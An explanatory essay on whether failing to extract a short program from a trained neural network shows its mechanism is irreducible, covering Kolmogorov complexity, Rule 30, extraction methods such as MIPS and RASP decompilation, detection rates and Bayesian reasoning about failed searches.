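# Does failing to find a short program show that a neural network's mechanism is irreducible?

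## What it means to call a network's mechanism irreducible

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The result is a file of numbers, with millions of them for an image classifier and terabytes of them for the largest language models. Anyone who has the file can run the network and inspect every quantity inside it, but hardly anyone would say they know from the file how the network recognises a cat.

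Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe the computation a trained network's weights carry out. Here, "mechanism" means the computation by which the network, or part of it, turns inputs into outputs. In symbolic extraction, an especially demanding form of this work, a researcher rewrites the mechanism as a program or formula in a chosen description language. The language has a fixed set of primitives, which are built-in operations that can be used just by naming them, and rules for combining them.

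Whether a network has a short program depends heavily on the primitives the language provides. Take a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when most of the inputs are 1. In a language that can count, the program counts the ones and checks whether the total is above three. In a language that allows only AND-clauses joined by OR, the shortest program has 35 clauses, one for each way of choosing four inputs out of seven.

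The search for a short program to replace a network's weights often fails because every candidate is wrong on too many inputs or is nearly as large as the weights. Some researchers then conclude that the mechanism is irreducible, meaning that it has no short description. We need a definition of "short" to say what would make that conclusion true.

### The length of the shortest program

Fix a description language L and an object x, which may be any string of bits, a weight file included. The shortest-program length of x in L is the number of bits in the shortest program of L that outputs x and then stops:

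```
K_L(x) = min { |p| : p is a program of L, and running p outputs x }
```

where |p| is the length of p in bits. If L has no program for x at all, the length is infinite. That happens easily with a domain-specific language (DSL), a language built for one kind of task and often unable to express every computable function. It cannot happen to a finite string in a universal language, one in which a programmer can write an interpreter for every other programming language. The idea of an interpreter goes back to Alan Turing's universal automaton of the 1930s, a single machine that imitates any other machine once it has a description of it. Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, compared this ability to reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions.

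When L is universal, K_L(x) is called the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The invariance theorem bounds how much it can vary between universal languages, and no algorithm can compute it for every x.

Any language L that can quote data has a program that says "print the following" and then lists x. So K_L(x), the length of the shortest program for x in L, is at most the length of x plus the few bits needed for the print instruction. If the shortest program is about that long, L has no better description of x than x itself. Weaker claims of irreducibility need to specify a program length. A mechanism is irreducible relative to L if L has no program for it below a stated length, within a stated error. It is absolutely irreducible if the same holds for every language in some stated wide class. Without the length, the error and the language, the claim that a mechanism has no short program is hard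 to support or refute.

A claim of this kind must also name what the program should reproduce. The strictest target is the exact list of weights, and much of that list makes no difference to what the network does. Somebody could reorder the 512 units of a hidden layer, moving each unit's connections along with it, and get a different file that computes the same function. The number of such orderings is 512 factorial, so roughly 3,875 bits of the file may record nothing except the order of the units. A looser target is the input-output function: the right output for every possible input, including images of pure static that no camera will ever take. Looser still is behaviour within a stated error ε on a stated set of inputs D:

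```
K_L(f; D, ε) = min { |p| : p is a program of L, and
                     p(x) is within ε of f(x) for every x in D }
```

A short program might reproduce a network's weights, the function they compute, or only the network's rough behaviour on ordinary inputs. Each target is less demanding than the one before, so its shortest program can be longer by at most a constant. A program for the weights becomes a program for the function once code to run the network is added, and a program for the whole function already covers any subset of inputs. Evidence that the weights have no short program therefore does not show that the behaviour has none. But if even rough behaviour on ordinary inputs has no short program, then neither the function nor the weights have one. Most claims in the literature do not specify the target, which makes them hard to compare.

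### Von Neumann, Marr and the trained network

Von Neumann's Hixon lecture contains an early form of the claim. A few years before, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann asked whether the verbal description or the network would be more manageable. How an eye might pick out straight-sided triangles is easy to describe, but people also see triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with no sides at all and only some shading, and the description gets longer with each kind. Triangles are also only a small part of visual analogy in general. He thought the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest definition of visual analogy, and that an object of this kind might be "the simplest description of itself".

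He said only that it was "not at all certain" that such objects do not exist, and that some results in modern logic, which he left unnamed in the passage, suggested that one should expect them. He compared the brain's wiring only with "the usual literary or formal-logical method", meaning the description languages of 1948, and warned that nobody had a right to assume those notations suited the subject. He still believed that the field needed a new and essentially logical theory. He can therefore be read as claiming irreducibility relative to existing languages, which is a reason to look for another one.

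The vision scientist David Marr (1977), writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, turned the idea into a classification. A problem has a Type 1 theory when one can say what is to be computed and why, separately from any procedure for doing it. The Fourier transform has such a theory, and engineers choose among several algorithms for it according to their hardware. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr offered protein folding only as a promising candidate for this type. At any moment only a few of the forces on the chain matter, but those few are decisive, and if most interactions are crucial at some stage, any simplified theory that drops some of them will be inadequate. In a footnote, he allowed a spectrum of cases between the two types.

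Marr also pointed out that researchers can never be quite sure whether a problem has a Type 1 theory, and that "failure to find one does not mean that it does not exist". A big, clumsy program that works may hide the decisive choices among small administrative ones, so that its builders cannot tell whether something simple underlies it.

Marr thought the opposite mistake was just as real. Béla Julesz had proposed a clean theory that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain first- or second-order statistics. Julesz then found textures that differ in second-order statistics but still look the same, and Marr gave up the clean theory for an untidy set of grouping processes. So a person who finds no Type 1 theory may be looking at a problem that has none. In such a case, Marr wanted separate evidence that no Type 1 theory exists.

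In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) applied the question to trained networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it has learned in millions of weights. People understand the code and teach it to students, but neither author nor anyone they knew felt they understood the trained network.

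Their first argument compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and a player needs only three rules to never lose. Go has more than 10 to the power 10^48 possible games, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and human authors have largely failed to distil good play into instruction books. The number of games supports the argument less than it seems to, because tic-tac-toe has many games but needs few rules, and perfect play at Go also has a short program, which follows every continuation to the end and keeps the best move. That program would fit on a page but would never finish running. (Marr had made a similar point about chess, which exhaustive search solves in principle without providing the theory people wanted.) The "instantaneous valuation of a position" is what has no known compact form, so the Go example concerns programs that are both short and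 fast.

Their second argument seems to me considerably better, 

because it rests on information and not on the number of games. Much of what people know about the world follows from nothing simpler. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, a famous song has red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know some 30,000 categories of objects, and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. If facts like these are independent of one another, a change of language will not shorten them unless the new language has the facts built in. The argument bears on what a network stores, however. The procedure that consults the store might still be short, and the two authors themselves propose dividing a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data.

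They expect broadly capable systems to be hard, or perhaps impossible, to compress. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not "readily" shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, though they point to a possible exception. They also allow that an "intermediate language" might exist, and they propose a test for it. A person who had it could write a strong Go player or image recogniser in high-level code, without training a network. Failing that, they suggest that researchers start looking for a proof of impossibility.

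In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use this argument to criticize mechanistic interpretability itself. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into such an explanation. If someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compression also tends to lose the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

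Those two sizes differ by a factor of a billion, so a program could be much shorter than the weights without contradicting the essay. A program a thousand times shorter would still fill a gigabyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. Their doubt is mostly about short descriptions in terms of small parts.

The essay also quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules existed for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Marr warned against this inference. Decades of failure by able people are some evidence that no such rules exist, but the strength of that evidence depends on which rules they tried and what terms they wrote them in.

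### No short description, no shortcut, no readable account

So far "irreducible" has meant that a thing has no short description. Stephen Wolfram uses the word to describe the time needed to predict a system. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he called a system computationally irreducible when the only way to find out what it will do is to simulate or observe it directly. The paper treats finding the simplest model of given data as a separate problem that is undecidable in general.

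In a third sense, a mechanism is irreducible if no person could follow any description of it. A complete description may still exist, as a recent proof shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Every step is explicit, but no human can digest the whole proof.

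The cellular automaton called Rule 30 separates length from time. It consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), which all update together. The next colour of a cell depends on the cell and its two neighbours:

```
new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)
```

There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits fix the rule, and those bits, 00011110, are the number 30 in binary. Starting from a single black cell, the next rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and no one has found a pattern that it settles into. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counted 500,025,038 black cells among its first billion cells. He found no regularity in the column with many statistical tests, and he failed to train a neural network to compute it with less work.

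Yet a very short program can generate those billion bits. It needs the eight bits of the rule, the starting cell, about 30 bits for the number of steps, and a loop. Someone who had only the column and ran the same tests would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that it had no pattern.

Rule 30 has no known shortcut. Running it directly to the nth row takes on the order of n² cell updates. Rule 150, whose formula differs by a single term, has a shortcut for the columns beside the centre. Their value in row n depends on whether n, written in binary, ends in an odd or even number of zeros, which takes about log n steps to check. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing Rule 30's nth centre cell requires at least on the order of n steps. He strongly suspects that it does, but has no proof. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports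 of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) appeared.

Natal and Al-saadi (2024) found a modest speed-up in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*. They compose the rule with itself k times to get a new rule that jumps k rows at once. The new rule's table has 2^(2k+1) entries, so it grows from 8 bits to 32, 128 and 512 as k goes from one to four. With the best choice of k, the work falls from order n² to order n²/log n. A longer table makes the run faster, but the table quickly becomes very large. At k = 27 it would fill 4.5 petabytes, and they estimate that it would take about 60 years to overtake a well-optimised ordinary simulation.

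The description of Rule 30 can also be long if it is written in an unsuitable language. A finite automaton with output is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. To generate Rule 30's centre column, it reads the digits of n one by one and outputs the nth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* proves that any such machine that generates the whole column, reading binary digits from the lowest up, needs at least 8,191 states. The proof exhibits 8,191 different stretches sampled from the column, each of which needs its own state. The column is therefore irreducible relative to small automata of this type, even though it has a tiny program in any ordinary programming language.

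"No known shortcut" means that nobody has found one yet, and a later search may succeed. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026), describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that studied small Turing machines. For 11 six-state machines with no documented analysis, the system found and formally proved compact rules that cover many steps of the computation at once. Whether those machines ever halt is still unknown, so a shortcut through a computation's steps does not necessarily answer every question about its outcome.

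Arguments about networks sometimes go from the claim that there is no faster way to predict a network's behavior than running it to the claim that the network can't be explained. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram built very simple learning systems and found that their inner workings were complicated. He concluded that one cannot expect a "global human-level explanation" of how a trained system works, because training picks up processes that he expects to be computationally irreducible, though people might still build laws from "pockets" of reducibility. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI agent is, in general, to run it. A commenter replied that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, without running it, but that a person who roughly knows how it works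 can predict that it will win. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since a system can have a short, useful account of its design even when there is no shortcut to predicting every detail of its behavior.

### The argument from a failed search

With these distinctions in place, the inference from a failed extraction to irreducibility comes apart into four statements:

1. A search in language L found no short program for the mechanism.
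2. So L contains no short program for it.
3. So no description language contains one.
4. So the mechanism has no compact explanation.

The first statement reports one search, made by certain people or software, for a certain time and by a certain method. The second covers every program of L below the stated length, including those the search never reached. How well the first supports the second depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the method finds a short program when one exists. Published reports of failed searches seldom include an estimate of that rate, and this is where Marr's warning applies.

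The lack of a short program in L does not show that every language lacks one, because anyone can invent a language in which the whole mechanism is a primitive with a one-letter name. The broader claim needs a reference class, meaning the set of description languages allowed, and a rule for counting the bits needed to define new primitives. The inference can fail even among sensible languages. No small automaton generates Rule 30's centre column, but a very short program in an ordinary programming language does. In his remark about pedestrians, Hinton goes from a failed search to the absence of any simple rules in one sentence.

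The last statement conflates having a short program with having an explanation. A program that plays Go by exhaustive search is short, but a player would learn almost nothing from it. A program may also match a network's outputs using a very different method from the network's. Conversely, a mechanism that contains a large table of facts has no short complete program, but a person might still explain in a paragraph how the network looks things up.

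## What a failed search for a short program shows

A search that tries every short program can prove that none of them works. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language L contains a program of at most 40 bits that reproduces a network's outputs on a fixed list of inputs. About 2.2 trillion bit strings are that short. A computer that tests a million of them per second finishes in about 25 days, and if none of them works, L has no such program.

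Some programs in a universal language never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so the researcher has to set a limit of T steps and abandon any program still running. The enumeration then rules out only short programs that finish within T steps. If there is no time limit, Chaitin's theorem restricts how large a lower bound on program length anyone can prove. In a DSL without loops, every program stops, so this problem doesn't arise.

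A bigger obstacle is the number of programs, which doubles with each extra bit. At 60 bits, the length of seven or eight characters of text, the same computer would need about 73,000 years. Researchers therefore use heuristic searches, which test a tiny part of the language, chosen by a rule of thumb. Genetic programming keeps the candidates that score best and mutates them. Symbolic regression looks for formulas, often in the same way. A failed heuristic search rules out only the programs it ran, which leaves the claim about L unproven. The failure can still be evidence, but its strength depends on the method's detection rate.

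### Measuring a detection rate: MIPS

Measuring a detection rate requires tasks that certainly have a short program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides 62 of them. The paper uses them to test MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automatically turns a trained network into Python code. Each task maps lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Examples include adding two binary numbers, reporting the largest number so far, and checking whether brackets balance. A programmer can write a program for any of them in a few lines.

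MIPS starts by training a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. One function updates the hidden state and another reads the answer from it:

```
h_i = f(h_(i-1), x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

The method trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test item right. Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which no network did so.

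The weights of the resulting network look random, partly because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix does not change the outputs if the weights applied to it undo the multiplication. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the network through five transformations. One separates the components of the hidden state so that they interact as little as possible, and the last rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. These steps can make the extracted program much simpler. For the task of summing the last five numbers, the program extracted without them contains many constants such as 198, 483 and −187, while the program extracted with them passes each number down a row of five variables and adds the five up.

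Next, MIPS turns hidden states into symbols. In the network for binary addition, some 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which represent two bits (the output digit and the carry). MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. In other networks, the states form a grid, and MIPS recovers their whole-number coordinates. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the four points can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.

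Once the states are bits or integers, f and g are lookup tables, and the last step of MIPS is to find short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, MIPS writes several correct Boolean formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then a brute-force search over a small set of operations.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. For binary addition, it rediscovered the carrying method taught in school. GPT-4 Turbo, which worked from example inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Neither solved the other 19, although all of them have short programs.

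MIPS failed on some tasks very similar to ones it solved. It found the program for a running total modulo 3 but failed for modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. These failures don't show that no short program exists, because in Python each missing program differs from the modulo 3 program by a single digit. Similarly, MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits but not for the last four.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails, both of which arise when it turns hidden states into symbols, before it searches for a formula. Sometimes the hidden states are close to a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table, and no simple formula fits a table with these errors. A person looking at the same table can often see the function at once. In other cases, such as reporting which number has occurred most often, the network stores a quantity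 that varies continuously, so it lacks the discrete states that MIPS requires.

The fraction 32/62 needs caution because a network may not run the short algorithm that exists for its task. All 62 networks answered their test items correctly, so a short program for the task also reproduces the network's behaviour on those items, but the network may get its answers in a different and longer way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all compute running parity with 100% accuracy. By the paper's threshold, the smallest group of hidden units that carried the computation had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A network can also fail to learn the rule behind its training labels. Stephen Casper set a puzzle that asked people to recover the function he had used to label a transformer's training data. *Solving the mechanistic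 interpretability challenges* explains how the network assigns labels and argues that it never learned Casper's function. So in some of the 30 networks where MIPS failed, the mechanism itself may have no short program, though nobody has counted how many.

### What later systems find

One way to raise the detection rate is to make the network easier to read. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weights to Code* with the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In their version, each part of the memory is a separate number, and each component of the network either fetches one of these numbers or does simple arithmetic on two of them. They extracted programs with perfect accuracy for 20 of 24 integer tasks, taken mostly from the MIPS list, whereas MIPS had solved 21. The gain was in five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which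 MIPS could not attempt.

Two features of this work affect how to interpret such scores. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula language could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the score covers only tasks chosen to suit the method. They also changed a network's mechanism without changing its task. A network that had to report the larger of two numbers normally used arithmetic, but when they removed the arithmetic components, it learned to look for the larger number and copy it.

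Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small, ordinary transformers. RASP is a family of small languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If one normalising step inside the network behaves almost linearly, they can rewrite the whole network as an equivalent program in their own dialect of RASP. The first version can be very long, and it had 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string. They then delete lines that make little difference to the output and, where they can, replace tables of learned numbers with named primitives, which reduced that program to three lines. They count an extraction as a success if the program gives the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs.

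The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks trained on short inputs also handled longer ones, and for nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. It failed for every network that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues regard these cases "not as a failure of the method, but as an interesting scientific insight". They have better grounds for this than most people who report a failed search, because earlier theory had linked the ability to handle longer inputs with short RASP programs. There was therefore reason, before any search, to doubt that these networks had one.

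The results from Huang and colleagues also show how their method can miss a short program, as they acknowledge. The method extracted no program for five of the 14 languages, even though the networks for those languages generalised. For strings of balanced brackets, it extracted programs at nesting depths of two, four and twelve, and the one for depth four has four lines. It failed at depth three because the normalising step in that network was not close enough to linear. Depth three alone seems unlikely to need a long program. The method also extracted programs from some of the networks where it had failed, once the program had to match the network only on inputs of the length used in training. Those failures therefore partly reflected how much behaviour the program had to reproduce.

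Language models that read weights have had the most striking success. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) studied a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without any training. Two language models then translated the network into Python in about four and six minutes. They could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also decompiled three other networks that language models had written, again without a mismatch.

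A detection rate near 100% on written networks may be weak evidence about trained ones. Astra had given only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero values, many of them in the hundreds, so that the units switch fully on or off. Training makes nearly all the weights nonzero, and most of them small. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to interpret them, it recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works, including which action does what.

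### What a search that sees only scores must cost

A method can miss a short program because of how it searches, regardless of the target. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) analyses methods, such as genetic programming and simulated annealing, whose only information about a candidate program is how many terms of a target sequence it reproduces.

A combination lock shows the difficulty. If each of four wheels clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. If the lock gives no sign until all four are right, the thief may need 10,000. In a program, the wheels are the choices left open, such as which operation to apply or which register (a storage slot) to read. Silva calls the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves the coupling width, written κ. If each choice has d options and m of the combinations improve the score,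 then in the worst case the search must score at least on the order of

```
(d − 1)^κ / m
```

candidates before it finds an improvement. The proof runs like a game against an opponent. Until the search has changed all κ choices at once, every score it sees is the same, so an opponent can keep the winning combinations among those it has not yet tried. With eight registers to choose from and ten coupled choices, (d − 1)^κ is already about 282 million. The bound rests on no unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

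It applies only to searches by score. In an example from Silva, a program has k open choices, each naming a register that holds either 0 or 1. The program's output encodes the k choices as the digits of a binary number, and any wrong digit makes the score zero. A search by score needs about 2^k / 2 tries on average, or about 550 billion when k is 40. But a person who looks at the first term of the output can work out the whole number with a few steps of arithmetic per digit.

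Knowledge about the target can therefore replace search. Silva proves that, under strict conditions, each bit of such knowledge at most halves the number of candidates left to score. One condition is that the score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target. With no knowledge built in and a large instruction set, the number of candidates to score in the worst case is close to 2 to the power of the length of the shortest program.

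Silva also built a search engine and ran it for up to ten minutes on each of 3,914 sequences, some from an encyclopedia of integer sequences and others from cellular automata. A program counted only if it was shorter than the data it reproduced and also predicted a stretch of the sequence that the engine had not been given. The engine found programs for 2,383 sequences, or 61%. Many sequences were duplicates, and it found programs for 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones, or 29%. Either figure could be used as the engine's detection rate, but a failed search would be stronger evidence that no short program exists if the rate were 61% than if it were 29%.

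Success also depended on how Silva wrote the sequences down. The engine received each integer sequence modulo a small number, which set how many symbols the sequence could contain. On one group of sequences, it succeeded 54% of the time with two symbols, 33% with three and 27% with four. Using more symbols keeps more of the original sequence, so the program usually has more to reproduce. Yet about 11% of the sequences in the population that included this group became easier with more symbols. For the sequence that counts the divisors of each number, the engine found a two-symbol program that predicted every unseen term, but the test rejected it because it was 0.45 bits too long. With more symbols, the same 104 terms carried more information, and a program of 97.7 bits passed.

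The cellular automata are the most useful part of the experiment here, because every one of them has a short program by construction. Rule 30's centre column looks random, but the engine found a program of 74.5 bits for its first 500 terms. Trying every program up to that length would take well over 800,000 years at a billion candidates per second. The engine solved 29 of the 35 distinct sequences that the 256 elementary rules produce, but only 180 of the 666 distinct sequences from a family of 2,187 rules with three cell colours. In an ordinary programming language, a program for any of these sequences needs only a simulator, which is the same for all of them, and the rule's number, which takes about 11 bits. The engine therefore probably missed a short program in most of the 486 failures, even though Silva reports that the output in such cases looked like something the engine could not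 compress at all.

A better search method would not remove every such miss. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Silva shows that if they do, then for every polynomial-time method there is a family of targets, each with a short and fast program, on which the method fails almost always. For example, a good stream cipher stretches a short key into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. Whoever has the key can write a short, fast program for the string, but a fast method that found such programs from the strings alone would break the cipher. Under the same assumption, no fast method has a high detection rate on every kind of target. The theorem does not make any particular failure likely to be a miss, however, because nothing suggests that trained networks are generally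 built like ciphers.

### How far a failure should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns a detection rate into a conclusion. Let π be the probability, before the search, that L contains a short program for the mechanism, and let q be the detection rate. Assume that the method never reports a program that does not work, which is easy to arrange because anyone can run the program and check. A search then fails either because there was a program and the method missed it, with probability π(1 − q), or because there was none, with probability 1 − π. So

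```
P(program exists | search failed) = π(1 − q) / (π(1 − q) + 1 − π)
```

In terms of odds, a failed search multiplies the odds that a program exists by 1 − q.

| Detection rate q | Starting from π = 0.5 | Starting from π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 32/62, the rate of MIPS | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

If the chance that a short program exists is 0.50 before the search, a failure by a method that works as well as MIPS did on its own benchmark lowers it to about 0.33. If the method finds 90% of short programs, a failure lowers the chance to about 0.09, which many people would accept as decent evidence that none exists. If it finds only 5%, a failure lowers the chance to just 0.49.

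The right-hand column is for someone who had good reason to expect a short program, perhaps because the task itself has one. Even a failed search with the 90% method leaves that person close to even odds that one exists. Someone persuaded by Lillicrap and Kording's argument about independent facts would start well below 0.5 for a large language model and end lower still, but the failed search would add little to that argument.

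Repeating the search helps only if the new attempt can find what the old one missed. If two independent searches, each with a detection rate of one half, both fail, the estimated probability that a short program exists falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.20. Running MIPS twice on a network that stores a continuous quantity would very likely fail twice for the same reason, so the choice of a second method matters. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), a genetic programming system solved 17 of 25 programming tasks and the language model GPT-4o solved 18, while at least one of them solved 23.

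Overlaps like this give a rough estimate of how many tasks both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. Here, the same calculation estimates the total number of tasks by multiplying the numbers each method solved and dividing by the number both solved. For the 25 programming tasks, this gives 17 × 18 / 12, or 25.5, which is very close to the true total. For MIPS and GPT-4, it gives 32 × 30 / 19, or about 51, compared with a true total of 62. The estimate is too low when both methods tend to solve the same easy tasks, and it cannot count programs that neither method can find. Still, a team with several extraction methods and a collection of networks could make this calculation, and the result would be more informative than reporting only that a search failed.

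### Why a rate from a benchmark may not carry over

The q in the formula is the detection rate for the kind of program that the network under study might contain, which benchmarks don't measure. Michaud and colleagues chose tasks with known algorithms, used the smallest networks that could learn them, and discarded the tasks that their networks could not learn. Each of these choices probably made extraction easier. An image classifier has millions of weights and no known algorithm to look for. If it does have a short program, that program might be 50,000 bits long, and nobody has measured how often any method finds a program of that length in a trained network. In such a case, q could be lower than 0.05.

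A system can be hard to understand even when people designed it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience data-analysis methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. According to the summary in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), the chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, and Jonas and Kording studied it running three video games. The methods gave results much like those from brains, but none showed how the chip works. The chip has a compact description, since people designed it from one. The methods were not looking for programs, so the study does not measure the detection rate of a method like MIPS. It does show several respected methods failing on a system with a simple organisation. They failed in much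 better conditions than any brain offers, because Jonas and Kording could run any experiment they liked.

Very small trained networks can also be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 weights, and it takes ten random numbers and outputs the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

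ARC partly explained how a trained network finds the second largest number in a sequence. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Others use the largest number when one particular item is left out, which helps find the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, although it has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16. ARC could explain five of the trained network's neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. Outside readers have since described more of the neurons, so the search is not over.

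By ARC's standard, an explanation should let someone deduce from the weights how often the network is right, at least as accurately as they could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. By a looser standard, the network has a very short program, since one line of Python that finds the second-largest number agrees with it on 95.3% of inputs. Nobody yet has a compact account of how the network does this, including the 4.7% of cases where it goes wrong. ARC offers the network as a challenge and does not say that such an account is impossible.

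### When many people have failed for decades

A long history of failure seems like stronger evidence than one brief attempt with an extraction tool. Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University bases a general argument on such a history in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026). If someone could fully explain a large language model, Cheng argues, a set of human-readable rules would describe what the model does on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s, in which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules cannot cover everything the model does, and that what they leave out is what makes the model valuable.

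Cheng uses "expert system" in two senses. His claim that any complete set of rules would be an expert system covers every possible rule set, but the historical record covers only those that people wrote. The weakness of those systems does not show that all possible rule sets are weak, just as 32 successes by MIPS do not show that only 32 tasks have short programs. Cheng also leaves out length. The weights of a language model, together with the code that runs them, are already a complete set of explicit rules, but they are far too long for anybody to read. Cheng would need to show that every complete set of rules is too long, and the history of expert systems does not show that.

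Cheng's explanation of why expert systems failed weakens the evidence further. He cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", meaning that experts have skills they cannot put into words. If so, interviewing experts is a poor way to find rules, and it would have failed whether or not short rules existed. By Bayes' rule, this low detection rate makes even forty years of failure weaker evidence than it seems. The failure is still some evidence, because people tried many approaches to many problems and would probably have found a very simple set of rules for, say, recognising speech.

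A recent reversal in computer science shows that the failures of very able people can be misleading. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Over several decades, researchers found algorithms that reduced the base below 2, but the number of steps still grew exponentially. Many came to assume that it always would. They called this assumption the Exponential Time Hypothesis and derived many other results from it.

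In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, and one at Anthropic found its own refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which Anthropic published that month, describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Decades of searching had therefore missed an answer that human experts could reach, at least once they knew it existed. One famous reversal does not tell us how often such assumptions turn out to be wrong. This case also concerns the speed of a program rather than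 its length, since everyone already knew that a program of a few lines could solve 3-SAT by trying every assignment.

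## How much a change of language can shorten a description

Suppose every program for some mechanism in language A is at least n bits long. Language B, which has different primitives, might allow a shorter program. If A is universal, a theorem from the 1960s limits how much shorter it can be.

### The invariance theorem

Let A be a universal language and B any programming language. Then there is a number c, which depends on A and B but not on x, such that

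```
K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c        for every x
```

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which exists because A is universal. The interpreter is an A-program, c bits long, that reads a B-program and runs it. Putting the shortest B-program for x directly after the interpreter gives an A-program that outputs x and is K_B(x) + c bits long. The shortest A-program for x can't be longer than that.

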